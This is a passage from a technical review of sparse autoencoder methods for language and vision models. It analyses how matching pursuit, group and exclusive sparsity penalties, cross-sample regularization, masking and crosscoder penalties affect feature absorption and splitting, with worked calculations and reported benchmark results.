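*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoder but not the loss. Its MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, a simpler version of the orthogonal matching pursuit mentioned earlier. At each step, it picks the atom with the largest inner product with the part of the activation not yet explained, then subtracts that atom's contribution. Unlike the orthogonal version, it does not readjust the coefficients of atoms it has already chosen.

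After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. Costa and colleagues expect this to suit hierarchies in which parents are perpendicular to their children but siblings may overlap. For example, the encoder would first choose "dog" and then match a breed to the remainder.

On a version of Bussmann and colleagues' synthetic hierarchy, ordinary SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE kept parent and child features separate but distorted the angles between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations when siblings overlapped slightly or moderately, but began to fail when they overlapped strongly.

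This success did not carry over to GPT-2. In *Tree SAE*'s tests, MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but much more absorption and splitting than even a TopK SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret. The greedy rule may explain the absorption. Suppose the dictionary contains $p$, $c$ and the absorbed atom $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. The input $p + c$ has an inner product of 1 with each of $p$ and $c$, and 1.41 with the absorbed atom. Matching pursuit picks the absorbed atom, the remainder becomes zero, and the parent latent never fires. The perpendicular remainder prevents the encoder from using the parent's direction twice, but the absorbed atom can still use it first.

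Measurements on vision models fit this account. Costa and colleagues found that atoms in MP-SAE dictionaries overlapped more than those in ordinary SAEs, although the atoms chosen for any one input overlapped less. An encoder that picks the closest match from many similar atoms would reconstruct well but leave gaps in the dictionary's general latents. Costa and colleagues present MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical and nonlinear features, not as a better SAE in general.

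### Cheaper penalties for some groups

*Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models through Geometric Regularization* (Li and Ren) stays closest to the original idea of a structured penalty. Its EWG-SAE divides the latents into five groups, each with a sparsity penalty half as strong as the previous group's. The workshop abstract reports less absorption with good reconstruction but gives no figures for either.

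Such weights could discourage absorption in the same way as Chaudhry and colleagues' adaptive weights. If no other latents in the two groups are active, separate latents have a lower penalty than a fully absorbed child when the parent's weight is less than 0.41 times the child's. One halving gives a ratio of 0.5, which is too high, and two give 0.25, so the penalty would discourage full absorption only if general latents ended up at least two groups away from their children, on the side with lower weights. This is plausible, since giving a low weight to a latent that fires often reduces the total penalty more, but the penalty does not require it.

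Li and Ren take negative correlations between the groups as confirmation of a hierarchy. If these are correlations between firings, they are weak support, because a child that fires only with its parent should make the correlation positive. The correlation would be negative if the parent stopped firing when its child fired.

### What each mechanism guarantees

The table compares a tree norm added to the loss, a gate, and a nested loss. The gate enforces its rule on each input, while every property of the other two depends on the result of training.

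| Mechanism | Holds on every input | Encouraged in training | Main ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree norm in the loss | nothing | the parent is active when its child is | the parent fires too weakly, or a latent in another tree absorbs it |
| Gate | the child is off when its parent is off | nothing about the parent's strength | the parent is almost silent, or unrelated to the child |
| Nested loss | nothing | early latents reconstruct the activation alone | hedging, or absorption between latents in the same level |

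The gate gives the strictest guarantee, but only about which latents are active. A nested loss guarantees less, but it affects how strongly a parent activates when its child is present, which is what matters for absorption. This may be why Matryoshka SAEs, which have no gate, reduced absorption about as much as Tree SAEs. Combining the gate with a nested loss makes sense because the gate explicitly links latents and the loss gives the parents something to represent.

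The closest comparison between the tree norm, a soft penalty, and a hard rule comes from image denoising. Jenatton and colleagues removed noise from 12 standard images using a fixed dictionary of wavelets arranged in a tree. At a medium noise level, the tree norm scored 26.4 decibels, while a penalty that counts the active groups of the same tree scored 25.3. A gain of one decibel means about 20% less squared error. The tree norm also shrinks values, which helps when part of each value is noise but would bias an analyst's estimate of how strongly a feature is present.

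No experiment described here fully separates the mechanisms. *Tree SAE* tests a nested loss with and without a gate, but it doesn't test a gate without a nested loss. Training an SAE with a tree-norm penalty on the same activations, with the same levels and L0, would show whether a penalty on the code can replace the nested loss's extra reconstructions.

Both gated designs also give each latent a single parent. The latent for "short" can be tied to "starts with S" or to "adjective" but not to both, and it can still absorb the one it isn't tied to. A Matryoshka SAE assigns no parents, so any number of general latents in earlier levels can fire alongside a specific one.

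## Overlapping groups, and groups that span samples, modalities or layers

Overlapping groups let a latent have several relatives at once, which a tree does not allow. Other penalties group a single latent's values across a batch of inputs, an image and its caption, or a region of an image. Crosscoders, which use one code for several layers or models, require a similar choice about how to add up the lengths of atoms. Most of these penalties target some form of splitting. The best evidence on absorption comes from the penalty over batches, though much of that penalty's effect may come from pushing atoms apart rather than from the grouping.

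### Neighbouring atoms on a grid

Mairal and colleagues placed 400 atoms on a 20 by 20 grid whose edges wrap around. Each 3 by 3 block of positions forms a group, so each atom belongs to nine groups, and the penalty adds up the Euclidean lengths of all the groups. They trained this "topographic" dictionary, and a version with 4 by 4 blocks, on 100,000 image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. The atoms became edge-like patterns that change smoothly from one grid position to the next. The evidence is visual, and they did not measure whether the map helps in any task.

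The grid weakens the reward for absorption but does not remove it. Suppose the latents for the parent and child atoms $p$ and $c$ are adjacent on the grid. Six groups contain both latents, and each latent also belongs to three groups without the other. Let the penalty be one ninth of the sum, so that a latent firing alone adds its own value. On the input $p + c$, the penalty is 1.61 for separate latents and 1.41 for full absorption, compared with 2 and 1.41 under the $\ell_1$ norm. The penalty is lowest, at 1.34, when the absorption degree $\delta$ is about 0.65 and the parent latent fires at about a third of its proper strength.

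A grid could make some splitting easier to notice. The penalty is lower when two fragments that fire on the same input are neighbours, so an analyst who finds one could look next to it for the other. But if two fragments never fire together, as when algebra and geometry latents fire on different tokens, the penalty is the same wherever they are on the grid.

### One latent's values across a batch

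Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, trace both failures to losses that treat each input separately. Their penalty, Cross-sample Consistency Regularization, uses the matrix $Z$ of codes for a batch, with one row per input and one column per latent. The group is a column, meaning all the values of one latent on the batch. For each latent $i$, the method finds the latent $j(i)$ with the most similar atom and adds

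$$\rho_i^2 \left( \|Z_{:,i}\|_2 + \|Z_{:,j(i)}\|_2 \right)$$

to the loss, averaged over all latents. Here $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two atoms, or zero if the cosine is negative. The weight $\rho_i^2$ protects unrelated latents, which would otherwise face pressure to merge.

A column norm penalises an extra firing less when the latent already fires on other inputs in the batch. If a latent fires at strength 1 on 100 inputs, its column has length 10, and one more firing at that strength adds only about 0.05. The same firing adds 1 if the latent is silent on the rest of the batch. A general latent therefore adds little to the penalty by also firing on "short".

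#### Where the penalty is smallest

Jin and colleagues analyse one parent and one child, leaving out the weight $\rho^2$. Let $A$ be the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child, $C$ the same sum on inputs with the child, and $B$ the sum of the child's squared strengths. At absorption degree $\delta$, the two column norms add up to

$$L(\delta) = \sqrt{A + (1-\delta)^2 C} + \sqrt{B + \delta^2 C} .$$

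The paper uses $\alpha$ for $\delta$ and defines it inconsistently. Its formula for the child's atom gives the parent's direction at $\alpha = 0$, but the text describes the two atoms as perpendicular there. The expression above matches the paper's tabulated latent values, which fit a child atom along $c + \delta p$ when both features have strength 1.

The minimum follows from a picture of two arrows, $(\sqrt{A},\ (1-\delta)\sqrt{C})$ and $(\sqrt{B},\ \delta\sqrt{C})$. Their lengths are the two terms of $L$, and together they always reach the same point. Their total length is smallest when they point the same way, which happens at

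$$\delta^\star = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}} .$$

The sum of norms is smallest at a level of absorption above zero whenever the child occurs, although Jin and colleagues describe it as pushing absorption toward zero. They report a median $A/B$ of 81.56, which gives $\delta^\star \approx 0.10$, so the parent latent would fire at 90% of its strength when the child is present. With $B = C = 1$, the sum at this minimum is 10.08, only slightly below the 10.09 at $\delta = 0$, while full absorption gives 10.45.

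The minimum depends heavily on how often the parent occurs alone. To support a large ratio, Jin and colleagues cite an example in which the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. With equal strengths, $A/B$ is only 4, and the minimum lies at one-third absorption. If a batch never contains the parent without the child, $A$ is zero and the minimum is full absorption. This could affect rare parents, since a feature that occurs once in 5,000 tokens will seldom appear twice in a batch of 2,048.

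The paper's guarantee requires $\delta$ to be at or above a threshold, beyond which more absorption increases the penalty. The threshold derived in the appendix is $\delta^\star$, but the formula in the main text is slightly different. Of 4,555 absorbed pairs in trained SAEs, 88.1% met the condition. The remaining pairs had little absorption, which the sum of norms would slightly increase. The guarantee therefore concerns the direction in which the penalty pushes a pair's absorption and does not imply that absorption disappears.

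When the two strengths are equal, however, the cosine between the two atoms is $\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the weight $\rho^2$ is zero at $\delta = 0$ and the weighted penalty is smallest there. The pressure to remove the last tenth of absorption therefore comes from the weight, which is smallest when the atoms are perpendicular, and not from the group norm.

The weight also makes the penalty small when two atoms have a low cosine. The atom for "short" has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. If its cosine with the general latent's atom is similar, the weight is 0.014, and the "short" latent's nearest neighbour may be some other latent. To save computation, training searches for neighbours only once every five steps and within random chunks of 8,192 latents, so it sometimes pairs a latent with a less similar one.

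#### Results on language models

The natural comparison is OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025). It also penalizes a high cosine between each atom and its nearest neighbour, but its penalty doesn't depend on how strongly the latents fire. Jin and colleagues trained both methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over five seeds at an L0 of 100, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. The KL score is 1 when the model's predictions from reconstructed activations match its original ones.

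| SAE | First-letter absorption | Main latents per letter | KL score | Cosine with nearest atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% ± 2.4 | 1.10 | 0.962 | 0.33 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% ± 0.7 | 1.07 | 0.960 | 0.19 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% ± 2.0 | 1.06 | 0.962 | 0.10 |
| C²R | 6.6% ± 1.9 | 1.04 | 0.963 | 0.10 |

On this layer, C²R reduced absorption by about two thirds without making reconstruction worse. OrtSAE, whose added penalty acts only on the atoms, achieved 87% of that reduction, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

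The evidence on splitting is weak because there was little splitting to remove. With 26 letters, an average of 1.10 main latents per letter means that two or three letters had a second one, and an average of 1.04 means that one did.

The next table gives absorption in single runs under other conditions, again at an L0 of 100.

| Setting | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
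| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, 1 billion tokens | 21.5% | 2.4% | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, different text | 19.2% | 1.6% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 10.9% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 14.7% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

C²R had less absorption than OrtSAE in every row, with a large gap on Llama-3-8B. These results are better evidence for the group norm than the five-seed comparison is, though each row uses only one run per method.

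In the paper's own figures, C²R has the lowest absorption only on Qwen3-8B, where the baseline had almost none. The Matryoshka SAE had less in the five-seed test and on the other 8B model, although Jin and colleagues state that C²R had the lowest in all three cases. They also argue that C²R is the better compromise because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less well, but the KL scores differ by 0.003 on layer 12 and are identical on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B.

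In an ablation, removing the weight reduced absorption slightly, from 5.9% with the full method to 5.2%, but lowered the KL score from 0.963 to 0.844. Applying the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours reduced absorption to 2.6%, with a KL score of 0.944. The column norms can therefore reduce absorption, but unless the pairs are chosen strictly, they also merge latents needed for reconstruction. Doubling the strength of the full penalty had a similar but milder effect, with 4.3% absorption and a KL score of 0.952.

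C²R also works with other encoders. Adding it to a TopK SAE reduced absorption from 26.8% to 7.5%, and adding it to AbsTopK reduced it from 14.1% to 8.5%. Adding it to OrtSAE reduced it only from 6.1% to 5.2%, as one would expect if C²R and OrtSAE's own penalty have similar effects.

### Remedies without groups

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a simpler penalty on atoms. It adds the squared inner products between all pairs of atoms to the loss of a TopK SAE, to make interventions on one feature disturb others less.

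Such penalties discourage absorption because an absorbed child's atom overlaps with its parent's, but they also penalise overlap that reflects a real similarity between two features. If 65,536 directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions were random, the average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour would be about 0.09. The average is 0.10 for OrtSAE and C²R, so the typical atom is hardly closer to its nearest neighbour than a random direction would be. This suits a hierarchy in which a child's atom holds only what the child adds to its parent, but it is wrong for features whose true directions are similar, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress them.

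Uniform pressure on atoms may also harm latents that fire rarely. OrtSAE left 4.6% of its latents dead, compared with 0.9% for C²R and 0.06% for BatchTopK. Jin and colleagues argue that their column norms protect rare latents by putting less pressure on latents with little activity. Their argument fits these figures, but they did not test whether it explains the differences.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the training text, not the penalty. They replace 30% of the tokens with "..." before the language model processes them, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. This is meant to break up combinations of features that merely tend to occur together. They tested the method on Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. The table gives full first-letter absorption, converted from their scores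 so that lower is better.

| Active latents | Pythia-160M, unmasked | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma-2-2B, unmasked | Gemma-2-2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 5.4% |
| 40 | 8.4% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 80 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 160 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Masking helped at every L0 on Pythia-160M, but only in the two sparsest settings on Gemma-2-2B. The paper doesn't report the spread across seeds, which matters because the differences are small. On Pythia-160M with 20 active latents, masking half the tokens reduced absorption further, to 10.4%, but explained variance fell from 72.2% to 69.5%.

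There is also reason to expect masking to have only a limited effect on absorption. Masking can separate two words that often appear together, but it cannot separate "short" from "starts with S", because every unmasked "short" still begins with S, so the strict hierarchy that rewards absorption remains. Masking might reduce feature hedging more, because hedging needs only correlated features, and it is severe in dictionaries this narrow. Narayanaswamy and colleagues did not measure hedging, but they found that classifiers built on the latents performed better on unfamiliar data, with gains of 1.5 points on Pythia-160M and 2.4 on Gemma-2-2B.

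### An image and its caption

Some models place images and text in a shared vector space, where a picture of a dog lies close to the caption "a dog". Ordinary SAEs trained on such vectors often split the dog feature by modality, learning one latent that fires on pictures of dogs and another that fires on the word.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, take their groups from the pairing. If $z$ is the code of an image and $w$ the code of its caption, the penalty is

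$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2} .$$

Each group contains one latent's two values, one for each half. A shared latent that fires at 1 on both halves adds 1.41 to the penalty, while two separate latents that each fire at 1 on one half add 2. During training, the method can also switch off the same random latents for both halves, so both codes can use only the remaining latents.

The paper proves that a better dictionary exists. Suppose a dictionary represents $n$ pairs with at most $K$ latents per vector, and no latent is used for both modalities. Then there is a dictionary with $n$ more atoms and at most $K+1$ active latents per vector that gives every pair overlapping codes. The proof uses an image atom and a text atom that point in similar directions, and replaces the text atom with the image atom plus a new atom for the remainder. But the theorem adds one atom for every pair, which is a huge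 number for a realistic dataset, and it does not show that training will find such a dictionary.

On SigLIP 2, an image-text model, the group penalty raised the number of latents that fired for both modalities from 3,206 to 6,584 out of 12,288, and adding masking raised it to 6,972. The number that never fired fell from 5,258 to 1,875. Kaushik and colleagues also classified ImageNet photographs by comparing each image's code with the codes of the class names. With CLIP, an older image-text model, accuracy was 30% for a TopK SAE, 35% with the group penalty and 37% with both changes. CLIP's original vectors reached 69%, so the codes still lacked much of the agreement between modalities. On SigLIP 2, accuracy rose less, from 45% to 48%.

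Kaushik and colleagues did not measure absorption, and the penalty offers little protection against it. If parent and child are present in both halves, every term is $\sqrt{2}$ times its $\ell_1$ value, so the penalty rewards absorption as $\ell_1$ does. If the picture shows a labrador and the caption is only "dog", the penalty instead follows the two-column formula for C²R with $A = B = C = 1$. Separate latents and full absorption then both give 2.41, and half absorption gives the minimum of 2.24.

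### Regions of an image

S²AE, the method in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, addresses latents that fire on scattered or unrelated patches, such as a "bench" latent that also fires on grass. It first divides each image into regions by clustering patches that attend to one another and lie close together. A group is one latent's values on the patches of one region. Let $s_j^g$ be the Euclidean length of latent $j$'s values in region $g$. For $G$ regions and $N$ latents, the two penalties are

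$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \sum_j s_j^g \quad \text{(group)}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2 \quad \text{(exclusive)}.$$

The group penalty favours solutions where a few shared latents fire in each region. The exclusive penalty squares the sum, so a latent that fires in two regions is penalised more than twice as much as one that fires in a single region. This favours latents that fire in only one region. Both penalties use values rounded to 0 or 1, so they depend on where a latent fires, not how strongly.

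An ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input, separates the effects of the two terms. Overlap with regions measures how much the patches where a latent fires overlap with the best-matching region. Agreement within regions measures how similar the active latents are across a region's patches.

| Penalties | Overlap with regions | Agreement within regions |
|---|---|---|
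| Neither | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The improvement in overlap comes from the exclusive penalty. The group penalty alone slightly improves agreement, but agreement is lower with both penalties than with neither. The overlap score also favours the method, because it uses the same clustering that defines the groups in training.

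S²AE's effect on shared latents is mixed too. At layer 15, the share of multimodal latents whose visual and textual descriptions match rose from 32% to 35%, but the share of described latents that were multimodal fell from 68% to 40%. Multiplying the two shares gives the fraction of described latents with a consistent meaning in both modalities, which fell from 22% to 14%. This fraction also fell at layers 10 and 20, but rose slightly at layer 5.

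The SAEs' explained variance stayed above 99%, but this may be a poor measure of reconstruction quality. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a few extremely large values can place nearly all the variance of a model's activations along one direction. Their SAEs for the text model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The same may be true for the related vision-language model.

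The main experiments on S²AE do not measure absorption, and the exclusive penalty could make it worse. In an image with a dog and a cat that each cover a region of nine patches, a latent that fires throughout one region has $s = 3$ there. An "animal" latent that fires in both regions contributes $(3+3)^2 = 36$ to the exclusive sum, while the "dog" and "cat" latents contribute 9 each. If the two specific latents absorb "animal", the sum falls by two thirds, from 54 to 18, while the number of active values only halves, from 36 to 18. The exclusive penalty thus increases the reward for silencing a general latent that should connect two regions.

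### Layers and models

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers or models from one shared code. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer or model. In a crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat-tuned version, a latent whose decoder direction for the base model has length zero suggests that chat training introduced the concept.

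The penalty affects how often such latents appear. For a latent with value $f$ and decoder directions $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$, the usual $\ell_1$ penalty is

$$f\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right).$$

This sum treats each model's direction as a separate group, so it can push one of them to zero. A joint length, $f\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2}$, would put both directions in one group. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways in which the sum makes a shared concept look exclusive to one model:

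- In complete shrinkage, a concept is weaker in the base model, and the penalty removes its base direction altogether. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the latent fires at 1, and the penalty's weight is 0.2. With the chat direction fixed, the best base direction has length 0 under the sum and about 0.09 under a joint length.
- In latent decoupling, separate latents represent the same concept in the two models. If the concept has strength 1 in both, one shared latent adds 2 to the summed penalty, and so do two exclusive ones. A joint length would give 1.41 for the shared latent and 2 for the pair.

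Decoupling is another form of splitting, but it occurs between models rather than between images and text. Penalizing a joint length would discourage it, but would also leave more latents with a small nonzero direction that a researcher must decide whether to count.

In their main experiments, Minder and colleagues test BatchTopK as the remedy rather than a penalty on joint decoder length. BatchTopK removes the direct penalty on decoder lengths, and a shared latent counts once towards the limit on active latents, while two exclusive latents count twice. They trained an $\ell_1$ crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, both at an L0 of 100. For each apparently chat-only latent, they measured how well its chat direction explained the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents in the $\ell_1$ crosscoder were also present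 in the base model, while most of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder were specific to chat.

They then added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split in half the 3,176 latents whose decoder lengths looked most exclusive to chat. Early in a response, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the $\ell_1$ crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the useful latents. With all latents included, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap, so the penalty changed how the code divided information among latents more than how much information it captured.

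False exclusives may also be harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on several unrelated things. Minder and colleagues found that, in the $\ell_1$ crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had the lowest interpretability scores.

Their main experiments do not measure absorption, and penalizing a joint length would not reduce the incentive for absorption. If a parent and child are present with equal strength in both models, full absorption lowers the summed penalty from 4 to 2.83 and the joint penalty from 2.83 to 2. Each penalty falls by 29%, the same as under the ordinary $\ell_1$ norm.
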